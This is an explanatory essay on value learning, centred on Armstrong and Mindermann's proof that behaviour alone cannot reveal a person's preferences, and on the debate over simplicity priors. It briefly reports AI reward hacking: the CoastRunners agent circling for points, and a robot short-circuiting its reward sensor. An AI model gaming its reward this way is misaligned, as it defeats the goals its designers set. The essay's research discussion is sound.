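# Whether hardcoded assumptions can avoid impossibility results in value learning

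## What is value learning, and what counts as a hardcoded assumption?

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what a person or group wants from data about them, so that the system can act on it. The data may be recorded choices, demonstrations of a task, answers to questions, or comparisons between outcomes. Researchers pursue value learning because people are bad at writing down what they want in a form that a machine can pursue. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite the racing game CoastRunners, where an AI agent trained to score points found a bug that let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles, and never finished the course.

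*What is ambitious value learning?* gives the main reason for a system to learn what people want instead of copying what they do: imitation can at best match human performance, while a system that knew what people care about could do better for them than they do for themselves. Suppose a navigation system has a year of trips by a driver, Ana. If it copies her, it has no example to follow when her usual road closes, and it will miss the same exit that she misses on dark evenings. If it knows she wants to get home quickly and safely, it can plan a new route and take the exit. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that a description of goals carries over to changed surroundings better than a description of behaviour.

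To do better than Ana, the system has to identify which of her actions are mistakes, a difficulty that recurs throughout value learning.

### The basic terms

A *state* is the situation an agent is in, such as Ana at a particular junction at half past five in the rain. An *action* is something she can do there, such as turning left. Her *policy* describes what she would do in every situation, including at junctions she has never reached. A *reward function*, written R, describes what she wants in numbers, such as minus one for each minute on the road and minus a hundred for a scrape.

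Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *planner*, written p, for the map from a reward function (what a person wants) to a policy (what the person does). Ana's planner includes all her rationality and all her biases, such as her knowledge of the roads, her habit of underestimating traffic, and her inattention when tired. If R is her reward function and π is her policy, then p(R) = π, and (p, R) is a *planner-reward pair*.

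*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) methods infer a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal. If Ana drives past the motorway entrance every day although the motorway would save her four minutes, a method that makes this assumption would infer that avoiding the motorway is worth at least four minutes to her.

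Nobody drives optimally, so later methods mostly assume *Boltzmann rationality*: people choose better actions exponentially more often, and their mistakes are random noise. The probability that an agent in state s takes action a is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect from taking a and carrying on from there, and the sum runs over every available action a′. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows towards infinity the agent always picks the best, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. Suppose one route takes Ana 30 minutes and another 35, and β is 0.2 per minute. The odds are then e to the power of 1, about 2.7 to 1, and she takes the faster route on 73% of days. Stretch the gap to ten minutes and the figure rises to 88%. Small mistakes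 are common and large ones rare.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a respectable argument for the Boltzmann formula. It considers a person who settles for results that fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average, and shows that the formula describes such a person with the fewest additional assumptions. The model is still an odd description of human limitations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann agent would have to estimate the value of every action exactly before adding its noise.

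*Regret* is the value a person loses when a system acts on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. It has nothing to do, in this sense, with feeling sorry. Armstrong and Mindermann write it as

Reg(π, R)(s) = V\*(s) − V^π(s),

the total reward that the best possible policy would earn from state s, less what the policy π earns, both measured by R. If the navigation system decides that Ana loves the coast road, and she only wants to be home, and the coast road takes twelve minutes longer, the regret is twelve minutes a day.

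A *prior* is the weight a system gives to each explanation before it sees any data. For example, most of us would think a stranger driving in the morning is more likely to want to get to work than to want to burn petrol.

*Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited data would single out one answer. Often the data only narrow the answers to a set, which is called *partial identifiability*. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every number in Ana's reward function and halving β doesn't change which trips the Boltzmann formula predicts, and her order of preference stays the same. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) makes the general point that choices fix only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. A more serious ambiguity arises if Ana never takes the toll road. She may hate paying, or she may not know the road is there, and the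 system can't learn which from another year of the same trips.

### What an impossibility theorem rules out

An impossibility theorem follows from stated premises. If the proof is sound, the conclusion can be avoided only by dropping a premise or adding one. The remaining questions are whether the changed premise is true and what harm would result if it is false.

The no-free-lunch theorems are the best-known impossibility results in machine learning, and the arguments about value learning draw heavily on them. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search algorithms, which look for the best value of a function by trying one point after another. They proved that if an algorithm does better than average on one class of problems, it does correspondingly worse on the rest. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives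 the example of two algorithms that are meant to find low values, one that moves downhill and one that moves uphill. Over all possible functions, and weighting each win by its size, the downhill algorithm loses as much as it wins.

A parallel theorem in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) covers learning from examples. With k possible outputs and a uniform prior over all functions, each output at an unseen point keeps probability 1/k, however many other points the learner has seen. For example, suppose Ana turns either left or right at each of ten junctions, and the system has seen her turn left at the first seven. Of the 1,024 possible patterns, eight fit these observations. She turns left at the eighth junction in four of them and right in the other four, so the probability of a left turn there is still 1/2.

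The conclusion depends on counting every pattern equally. For search, *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) states that all algorithms have the same average performance over a finite set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that reshuffling any function's values among its inputs always gives a function in the set.

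Roads and drivers are regular, so one could object that the real world is not uniform. Wolpert agrees that it need not be. In a later paper, *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he describes the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms and calls it a category error to read the theorems as a claim that all patterns are equally likely. But he argues that knowing the world is not uniform does not establish which algorithm to use. One has to say how it is not uniform and choose an algorithm that suits. He supports this with a second theorem, which averages over priors instead of functions. It shows that if one algorithm beats another under some priors, it loses correspondingly under all the others.

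Even standard practices such as cross-validation rest on an assumption of this sort. In cross-validation, a researcher tests several methods on held-out data and keeps the best. By the theorem, keeping the worst would do as well on average over all possible problems. Wolpert remarks that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would do that. The assumption behind keeping the best method is undisputed, but nobody has managed to write it down.

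So the general theorems do not show that value learning is impossible, any more than they show that software cannot recognise cats in photographs. They concern cases the learner has not seen, and they allow some algorithms to have advantages over others in head-to-head comparisons. Wolpert sees them as a reason to look for weak, reasonable assumptions that still beat guessing. However, the maker of a cat detector can test it on new pictures that someone has labelled. The maker of a value learner can check predictions of what Ana will do, but her trips do not come with labels saying what she wanted. A separate no-free-lunch theorem about preferences starts from this missing information.

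### Five forms of hardcoded assumption

A *hardcoded assumption* is a belief, prior, restriction or rule that the designers put into a value-learning system and that the system's data do not establish. Most proposals use one or more of five forms.

The most common hardcoded assumption is a fixed model of human choice, such as optimality or Boltzmann rationality. Stronger models let the system infer more about what a person values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* compares two assumptions about someone who is still learning a task. If the system assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero, it can generally recover only the preferred action in each state, not how the other actions compare. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can estimate the whole reward function, with an error bound that depends on how often the learner visited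 each state. It can learn more in this case because Boltzmann rationality assumes that worse mistakes are less likely, so how often the learner makes a mistake indicates how bad it is.

Designers can also put the assumption into a prior over explanations. A simplicity prior, for instance, gives more weight to explanations with shorter descriptions.

They can also restrict the possible rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to IRL, describes a self-driving car whose reward function is a weighted combination of chosen features, so the system only has to learn the weights from human driving data. This makes learning much easier, but a navigation system whose features are minutes, tolls and fuel cannot represent a wish to see the sea, so it will attribute Ana's choice of the coast road to something else. A much broader restriction usually goes unnoticed. *Toward a Theory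 of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the practice of training AI systems on people's preferences: that preferences adequately represent values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that fitting a model to preference data is a sound way to make it safe.

Designers can supply labelled examples, which record both what a person did and what she wanted. The system learns the planner from these examples and uses it to infer what people want when it has only their behaviour. This approach assumes that whoever labelled the examples did so correctly.

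Written rules specify directly which evidence to trust. In the comments under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant suggested that an AI system first learn how people want their lives to go, then help them live that way, and learn the rest of their values from those lives. Another replied that this hardcodes the rule that anything people do might be a mistake, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. The first participant answered that they were almost certainly mistaken about that too.

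### Which assumptions could data test?

An assumption's form does not determine whether it can be tested. Data can test part of Boltzmann rationality, because the formula implies that the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added. Pitis suggests this as a check for engineers designing artificial agents, but it works just as well on records of human choices, provided there are at least three options. People are likely to fail this test when options are similar. Suppose Ana splits her trips evenly between two routes of equal value, and the council then opens a near-copy of the first. The formula predicts that she will take each of the three for a third of her trips. But if she thinks of the two similar roads as one route, she will still take the original second route half the time. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on improving models of human behaviour for robotics, calls this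 the duplicates problem.

Other parts of the same model are beyond the reach of any such check, and the other four forms divide in a similar way.

| Form | What behaviour could test | What behaviour could not test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model of choice | Whether the model predicts the pattern of choices | Whether a regular departure from the model is a mistake or a wish |
| Prior over explanations | Whether the favoured explanations predict new choices | How to weigh explanations that predict the same choices |
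| Restriction on rewards | Whether any permitted reward fits, given the assumed planner | Whether a bad fit means a missing reward or a wrong planner |
| Labelled examples | Whether a planner learned from some cases predicts behaviour in others | Whether the labels name what the person wanted |
| Written rules | Whether people act as they say they want to | Which is the mistake when they do not |

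The right-hand column covers *normative assumptions*, which are hardcoded assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake. They distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. The term comes from Armstrong and Mindermann, who stress that observation alone cannot supply such assumptions.

It is easy to mistake a hardcoded assumption for a testable one. Suppose Ana takes the coast road home every evening, perhaps because she likes the sea, or perhaps because she wants to be home early and misjudges the time. This seems testable, since the navigation system could display both journey times. If she then switches to the inland road, the second explanation becomes more likely. If she stays on the coast road, concluding that she likes the sea requires a further assumption, that she takes in the displayed times and acts on them. A wish to be home early, combined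 with a planner that ignores displays, also predicts that she will stay on the coast road.

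## Why can behaviour alone not reveal what a person wants?

Ana's coast road is one instance of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. So any behaviour is consistent with any claim about what the person wants, given a suitable planner. They first posted the theorem in 2017, and NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published it in 2018 in the paper about Occam's razor.

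### The theorem and its one-line proof

The observer is assumed to know everything except the person's planner and reward function. There are finitely many states and actions, and the observer knows how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The observer also knows the person's whole policy, even for states that have never come up. Rewards lie between −1 and 1.

Assuming that the observer knows a person's whole policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, makes the problem easier, as a reply under the October 2017 blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* points out. A real observer would have far less information, perhaps a few months of receipts. If an observer who knows the whole policy still can't tell what the person wants, watching them further won't help, because the observer can already predict everything they will do.

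For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

The observations do not exclude this planner, even though it looks like a cheat because it ignores the reward function. More believable planners can do the same job. A companion result shows that a planner is compatible with π if it can produce π from at least one reward function. Observing behaviour therefore rules out planners that could never produce it, but does not rule out any reward function.

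The proof is easiest to follow if we assume the person always does the same thing in the same state, and so never learns. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the results also hold for people whose actions depend on their past.

### Four explanations of the same cake

Suppose Ben can buy cake or salad at a shop. He buys cake every weekday, and at lunch every Sunday he says he regrets it, though he could keep quiet. His remark is behaviour, like his purchases, so an explanation has to account for both. Here are four planner-reward pairs that do.

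| Pair | Reward function | Planner | Weekdays | Sundays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (p₁, R₁) | Cake 1, salad −1; voicing regret 1, silence −1 | Picks the action with the highest reward | Cake, since 1 is the highest | Regret, since 1 is the highest |
| Anti-rational (−p₁, −R₁) | Cake −1, salad 1; voicing regret −1, silence 1 | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Cake, since −1 is the lowest | Regret, since −1 is the lowest |
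| Indifferent (p₂, 0) | 0 for everything | Outputs Ben's actual policy for any reward function | Cake, by definition | Regret, by definition |
| Weak-willed (p₃, R₃) | Cake −1, salad 1; 0 for either Sunday action | Takes cake if it is within reach; on Sundays voices regret if the reward for salad is higher than for cake | Cake, since it is within reach | Regret, since salad has the higher reward |

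In the rational pair, Ben loves cake and gains something by saying he regrets it, perhaps because his doctor comes to Sunday lunch. The anti-rational pair reverses the sign of every reward and uses a planner that always picks the worst action. Armstrong and Mindermann define this planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the two minus signs cancel and −p₁(−R₁) = p₁(R₁). In the indifferent pair, which uses the constant planner from the proof, Ben wants nothing. In the weak-willed pair, he wants salad, can't resist cake in front of him, and tells the truth on Sundays.

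All four pairs predict cake from Monday to Friday and regret on Sunday, so Ben's receipts and remarks fit each of them perfectly. The pairs differ on what would be good for him. He wants cake according to the first, salad according to the second and fourth, and nothing in particular according to the third. Most people would confidently choose the weak-willed explanation, but this evidence doesn't favour it over the others.

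### Why more observation does not help

If we don't know Ben's planner, watching him in other shops, with other prices and goods, does not narrow the possible reward functions at all. It would help a great deal if we knew that he was rational. For example, if he paid £3 for the cake but refused to pay £4, we would know that the cake was worth between £3 and £4 to him. Some ambiguity remains even for rational agents, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a problem that economics and machine learning share.

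If the observer watches Ben in a hundred shops, the situations from all of them form one long list. Ben has a single policy over that list, so the theorem applies to it exactly as it did to his policy in the first shop. The constant planner now outputs what he does in a hundred shops instead of one.

The less artificial pairs can also be amended to fit new behaviour. Suppose the shop raises the price of cake to £6 and Ben switches to salad. This refutes the planner p₃, which takes cake whenever it is within reach. But a planner that takes cake only when it is within reach and costs less than £6 fits his behaviour, with the same wish for salad. In the theorem's setting, the observer would have known from the start what Ben does when cake costs £6, and would have used the amended planner from the beginning.

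Observation can therefore reject a combination of planner and reward function without rejecting the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann find this pattern in an earlier study by Owain Evans and colleagues. The study simulated agents walking round a small grid of vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle bars, and tried to infer the agents' tastes from their routes. The inference worked decently, but the researchers had allowed only six planners, none of them anti-rational. Even then, some results took the form "either the agent's choices are very noisy, or it fails to foresee its own temptations". Here, as with β in the Boltzmann formula, high noise and weak tastes look the same.

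### How badly can a helper go wrong?

The ambiguity would be harmless if nothing depended on it. Suppose, though, that an AI helper must stock Ben's fridge with either cake or salad. The food he wants is worth 1 to him and the other is worth −1. If he wants salad and finds cake, he gets −1 where he could have had 1, so the regret is 2. (Regret here is the value lost, not what Ben talks about on Sundays.)

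| What the helper stocks | Regret if Ben wants cake | Regret if Ben wants salad | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Salad | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Either, by the toss of a coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An uneven mixture has a higher worst-case regret than the coin toss. A helper that stocks cake three times out of four has an average regret of 0.5 if Ben wants cake and 1.5 if he wants salad. So the helper cannot bring the worst case below 1, which is half the maximum. It could have tossed the coin without ever having met Ben, so knowing everything he would do in every situation has not lowered the worst case.

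Armstrong and Mindermann prove the same bound for any set of states and actions. Write V\*(R) for the most that any policy could earn under the reward function R, and V(π, R) for what the helper's policy π earns. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of what π earns, so V(π, −R) = −V(π, R). Now add the regret under R to the regret under −R:

[V\*(R) − V(π, R)] + [V\*(−R) + V(π, R)] = V\*(R) + V\*(−R).

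The terms that involve π cancel. The two regrets always have the same sum, whatever the helper does, so at least one of them is half of that sum or more. The sum is also the largest regret that any policy could suffer under R, because the policy that does worst under R is the one that does best under −R. Choosing the R that makes the sum largest gives the bound:

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

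With cake and salad, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and the bound is 1, as in the table. Ben's behaviour fits every reward function, so the bound still holds when the worst case covers only the reward functions that fit his behaviour.

The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents with faulty reward signals. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any kind of fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether to ignore that reading and bake cakes instead, because the reading for cakes may be the false one and the shower may be where it ought to be. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, in which a reward of r (between 0 and 1) becomes 1 − r and the fault changes so that the robot sees the same readings.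 The true rewards in the two worlds add up to one per time step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. In Ben's case, the unknown planner takes the place of the unknown fault.

Everitt and colleagues did not find their result surprising. If every fault is possible, the readings have no connection with the true reward, so they took the theorem as a reason to specify the connection. Likewise, inferring what Ben wants from his behaviour requires specifying how the two are connected. The worst case is also a severe standard, because it gives full weight to explanations that almost nobody believes. A designer who is 99% sure that Ben wants cake can stock cake with an expected regret of only 0.02 (a 1% chance of losing 2), but the designer still needs a basis for being 99% sure.

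### Why data leave the odds where they started

In most of science it matters little if people begin with different priors, because enough evidence brings them together. Bayes' rule shows why this fails here. For two planner-reward pairs (p, R) and (p′, R′) and any data D,

P(p, R | D) / P(p′, R′ | D) = [P(D | p, R) / P(D | p′, R′)] × [P(p, R) / P(p′, R′)].

The left side is the odds after seeing the data, and the last bracket is the odds before. The middle bracket is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two pairs predicted the data.

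On an ordinary question, observed behaviour can overturn a strong prior. Suppose a designer thinks at odds of 99 to 1 that Ben tosses a coin each day to decide whether to buy cake, rather than always buying it. A purchase is twice as likely if he always buys cake, so each one doubles the odds in favour of that explanation. If he buys cake on ten weekdays in a row, those odds grow by a factor of 1,024, and the designer now believes at about 10 to 1 that Ben always buys cake.

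Suppose the designer puts the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of the rational pair over the weak-willed pair. Both pairs predicted every purchase and every Sunday remark with certainty, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 whether the designer observes ten weekdays or ten thousand. A second designer who started at 1 to 99 will stay there too. One designer stocks cake and the other stocks salad, and each expects a regret of 0.02. If Ben does want one of the two foods, the actual regret from one designer's choice is 2 every day.

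Data can still shift the total weight on "Ben wants cake" by eliminating some pairs of planner and wish, but the size of the shift depends on which planners the designers allowed. Suppose they consider only his weekday purchases and allow two planners, rational and weak-willed. Each is paired with a wish for cake and with a wish for salad, and all four pairs get equal weight. When Ben buys cake, he eliminates the pair of the rational planner and a wish for salad. Two of the remaining pairs include a wish for cake and one includes a wish for salad, so the odds that he wants cake rise from 1:1 to 2:1. They stay there however much cake he buys afterwards. If the designers also allow an anti-rational planner, the same purchase eliminates that planner's pair with a wish for cake and keeps its pair with a wish for salad. That leaves two pairs for each wish, so the odds stay at 1:1.

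Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the probability of Ben's behaviour given his reward function is undefined until someone specifies how likely each planner is. Those probabilities are an assumption, and they determine which of the equally well-fitting pairs of planner and reward function the system chooses. A preference for simple explanations is one such assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it favours the wrong pairs.

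People can easily make such an assumption without noticing. In a talk in July 2020, Armstrong gave the example of a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article. The programmer thinks "that's obviously not clickbait" and fixes the bug. But Armstrong argued that the filter had no objective fault and that the programmer had put their own values into it. This tends to work because people's values are similar.

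### Are the obvious assumptions enough?

The theorem may not matter much in practice if everyone shares the assumptions anyway. One reader argued this when the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, reposted Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* in a series on value learning. That morning, the reader had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich but could have stabbed themselves instead. The anti-rational explanation is that the reader wanted to stab themselves. The reader said that this single example is surely enough to reject that explanation, and that a few more would rule out most of the other silly ones.

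The anti-rational pair predicted the sandwich as well as any other pair did. The reader could reject it only by already knowing that being stabbed is bad, which is a very safe assumption but still an assumption about what people value. The reader was right that needing assumptions is no great argument against inverse reinforcement learning when there are plenty of natural ones to choose from. Armstrong agreed that obvious constraints rule out many reward functions, including the absurd ones in his post. But he did not think they leave only safe or reasonable ones, and he said that nobody had written down the natural assumptions in nearly enough detail to make the method work. The two never settled how many assumptions would be enough, and the theorem does not give a number. The cake example is harder than the knife example because sensible people who know Ben well could disagree about the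 cake, while hardly anyone needs persuading that being stabbed is bad.

### Hume's gap, and looking inside the head

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that are only about what is. In their version, Ben's behaviour is the "is" and his reward function is the "ought". Inferring his reward function from his behaviour requires a premise about how the reward function influences the behaviour, and the planner provides that premise.

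The comparison with Hume holds for the logic, since in both cases the conclusion follows once someone adds a bridging premise. It holds less well for the subject matter, because Hume was writing about morality, while what Ben wants is, on most views, a fact about Ben. We might therefore hope to find it outside his behaviour, for instance in his brain.

An appendix to the paper uses a poker game to show how observing a person's reasoning could reveal aims that their behaviour does not. Alice is playing against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting as if he has those cards. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money, works out the probabilities and expects to win. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that he will. These aims are opposites, but both lead her to call.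 An observer who could see her reasoning would know whether she had estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose.

But the observer would also need to know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents what she wants, and brains are not labelled. In his talk, Armstrong drew a simple agent as connected boxes, one marked "knowledge" and another "preferences", and showed that the two could be swapped once the labels were erased. Daniel Filan objected in the discussion that this idea of preference is too thin. He suggested that preferring something means being more inclined to choose it, so not everything in the head that affects decisions is a preference. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion is necessary. He said that each piece of structure researchers assume rules out a huge number of possibilities,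 but that the pieces in his diagram did not rule out nearly enough.

### What the reviewers questioned

The three NeurIPS reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper disagreed about it. One praised it warmly and thought it gave a theoretical reason to do more work on modelling human irrationality.

Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on humans, and that its main claim was unclear. The reviewer added that existing methods perform well enough although they do not recover the true reward function. A proof does not need an experiment, but the remark about performance is fair when the methods are used to copy someone who is good at a task, which the reviewer took to be their usual purpose. All four explanations of Ben's behaviour are equally useful for copying him. The choice between them matters only when a system tries to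 do better for him than he does for himself, which is the purpose of value learning.

The third reviewer argued that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the no-free-lunch theorem, and still saw little novelty in it after reading the authors' reply. This seems right for the regret bound, since both proofs pair each reward function with its opposite, though the bound is still true. The reviewer advised giving the theorem less space and concentrating on the paper's new and important claim that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem.

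## Is a preference for simple explanations enough?

When several theories fit the same observations, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This rule, Occam's razor, requires no assumption about whether Ben ought to eat cake, so it would be ideal to build into a value learner if it worked. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They proved part of their argument and left the rest as a conjecture, which critics have focused on.

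### How simplicity helps elsewhere

A proof about simplicity needs a way to measure it. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it. A list of a thousand lunches that are all cake has low complexity because a short program can print "cake" a thousand times. A list of a thousand coin tosses nearly always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can print it.

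A simplicity prior gives an explanation with complexity K a weight proportional to 2^−K. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold.

A preference for simple explanations is enough to escape most no-free-lunch theorems. Ana had turned left at the first seven of ten junctions, which left eight possible patterns, and weighting them equally gave a 1/2 chance that she would turn left at the eighth. Suppose the program for "always left" is five bits shorter than the program for each of the other seven patterns. If each bit saved doubles a pattern's weight, "always left" has a weight of 32 and the others have a weight of 1 each. The patterns with a left turn at the eighth junction then have a combined weight of 35, against 4 for those with a right turn, so the chance of a left turn rises to about 90%.

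The eight patterns make different predictions about the eighth junction, so watching Ana drive through it can show whether the preference for simplicity was a good idea. But planner-reward pairs that fit Ben's whole policy all predict the same behavior. If the sensible pair is twenty bits longer than a silly one, the odds against it start at a million to one, and nothing Ben does will change them.

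### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs, which reproduce a person's behaviour without giving a sensible account of what the person wants. The indifferent pair, from the cake example, has the constant planner p_π. In the greedy pair, the planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy pair negates both, so its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function gives -1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

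| Pair | What Ben wants | How to build it from any pair (p, R) that fits his behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Apply p to R to get π, write a planner that always outputs π, and attach a reward of 0 |
| Greedy (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what he does | Apply p to R to get π, write a reward of 1 for following π, and attach the greedy planner |
| Anti-greedy (−p_g, −R_π) | To do anything except what he does | Build the greedy pair and reverse both signs |

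The indifferent and greedy pairs imply that Ben never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy pair implies that everything he does is a mistake, so none of the three identifies his real mistakes.

Each step in the last column takes only a short program. To find the action with the highest reward, for example, a program loops over the actions and stores the best one so far. Suppose the shortest pair that fits Ben's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits, and none of the three constructions adds more than 200. We can then build each of the three pairs, including the indifferent one, from the shortest pair with at most 1,000,200 bits, so all three lie within 200 bits of the minimum. We don't need to know what the shortest pair is for the proof to work.

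The figure of 200 depends on the programming language. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them, but this amount can be as large as you like. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible account of Ben and every other pair takes billions of symbols. To exclude such tricks, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of the constructions, including the reversal of both signs, adds more than c bits to a pair. How small c has to be is a matter of judgement, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. Still, the condition is mild, because ordinary programming languages can express all of these constructions in a few lines.

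(p, R) and (−p, −R) always have about the same complexity, because reversing both signs adds at most c bits. If the sensible account is that Ben wants salad and is weak-willed about cake, another account of about the same length reverses every one of his wishes.

Even if the two pairs are about the same length, a simplicity prior may strongly favour one sign, because a gap of ten bits is a factor of a thousand in probability. But the theorem doesn't establish which pair is shorter, since reversing the signs twice gives back the original pair. A program that minimises costs can be just as short as one that maximises rewards. Any strong preference for one sign could therefore come from the details of the programming language rather than from anything about Ben.

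### The conjecture about the sensible pair

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these two results for any c-reasonable language. A simplicity prior would choose a degenerate pair over the sensible one only if the sensible pair were longer, which they conjecture but do not prove. They take a sensible pair to be one that agrees with human judgements about rationality. They have no formal definition of this and remark that a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

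The paper's main argument for the conjecture is that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail. It cites an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify how strong this effect is, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is most susceptible. Judging other people's mistakes feels easy, but that doesn't make it simple to specify, since social skills also feel easy and are hard to program.

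The sensible pair may also depend on who is judging. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about what rationality requires in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So even someone who knew all of Ben's behaviour would have to add information to reach one account of what he wants. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple method without finding one, which Armstrong and Mindermann call indicative but not a proof.

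### Would the same argument defeat physics?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that these arguments prove too much. If the argument about Ben were sound, he said, Occam's razor could not find the laws of physics either, and few philosophers of science would accept that. Physicists look for laws L and initial conditions C that together produce the history of the universe, E, so that L(C) = E. Here too there are degenerate pairs, such as empty initial conditions with the single law "E happens", or initial conditions that contain all of E with laws that do nothing. Both can be built from the true pair with a short addition, so both are almost as simple as the simplest possible pair. The true laws and initial conditions are also complicated, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without finishing.

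In his view, Armstrong and Mindermann had argued that the sensible pair is complex, but they needed to argue that it is more complex than the shortest program for the same behaviour. Suppose the shortest program that generates everything Ben does stores a wish for salad and a weakness for cake, and combines them. The shortest version of the indifferent pair would then have to contain that program plus a wrapper. The degenerate pairs would all be slightly longer than the sensible pair, so a simplicity prior would correctly favour the sensible one.

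This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove, but Kokotajlo doubts that it is true. He expects that a better science of the mind will explain behaviour in terms of many components, and that people will argue about which of them count as wishes.

Kokotajlo also gave an example in which simplicity seems to work. Suppose someone says they care about the poor, but gives little, and gives it conspicuously and to ineffective charities. Perhaps they do care, and a different weakness explains each lapse. Or perhaps they want other people to think they care. Both explanations fit, but the second is much simpler, and he thought we might well believe it for that reason. This is a fair point, although we also know from experience that people like to look generous, so simplicity may not be our only reason for believing it.

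Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that simplicity is good enough for predicting behaviour, just as it is for predicting physical events. But it cannot divide behaviour into a planner and a reward function, and a helper needs that division.

Kokotajlo objected that physicists also need to separate laws from initial conditions. To work out whether anyone would have launched missiles if the nuclear codes had appeared on the internet, we change the conditions and keep the laws. If the only law is "E happens", we would conclude that publishing the codes would have changed nothing. Shah agreed, and doubted that simplicity and accuracy alone would find a usable division even in physics. But he thought physics was more likely to have simple laws that hold whatever the initial conditions. He would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove all their behaviour.

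Other readers in the same discussion raised a further difference. Physicists can set up new conditions in a laboratory and see whether the same laws still hold, but nobody can give Ben a different reward function, keep his planner fixed and see what he does. The comparison with physics therefore supports Kokotajlo's case less than it first seems to, though his point about the gap in the proof does not depend on it.

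### Armstrong's answers

Armstrong agreed that the conjecture has much weaker formal support than the rest of the argument. But he said the sign problem remains even without the conjecture, since (p, R) and (−p, −R) have about the same complexity. Kokotajlo replied that any theory has a counterpart that differs by two changes that cancel out, so if this were a problem, Occam's razor would be useless everywhere. Armstrong answered that Occam's razor does work elsewhere, and that this shows preferences are different.

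I think Armstrong is right about this. Physicists could swap the labels "positive" and "negative" for electric charge throughout their theories without changing any prediction or leaving any engineer worse off. But if a helper swaps the sign of Ben's reward function, it makes the same predictions about him but fills his fridge with the wrong food.

Armstrong also gave a better argument for the conjecture. From a sensible pair, we can calculate how far each of Ben's actions falls short of the best he could have done. So the program for that pair has to contain enough information to produce both his behaviour and a long list of shortfalls. For the indifferent and greedy pairs, that list is all zeros. Armstrong compared this to two compressed files, one that unpacks into a photograph and a blank page, and another that unpacks into the same photograph and a detailed picture. The second file has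 to be larger, unless the detailed picture can be worked out from the photograph.

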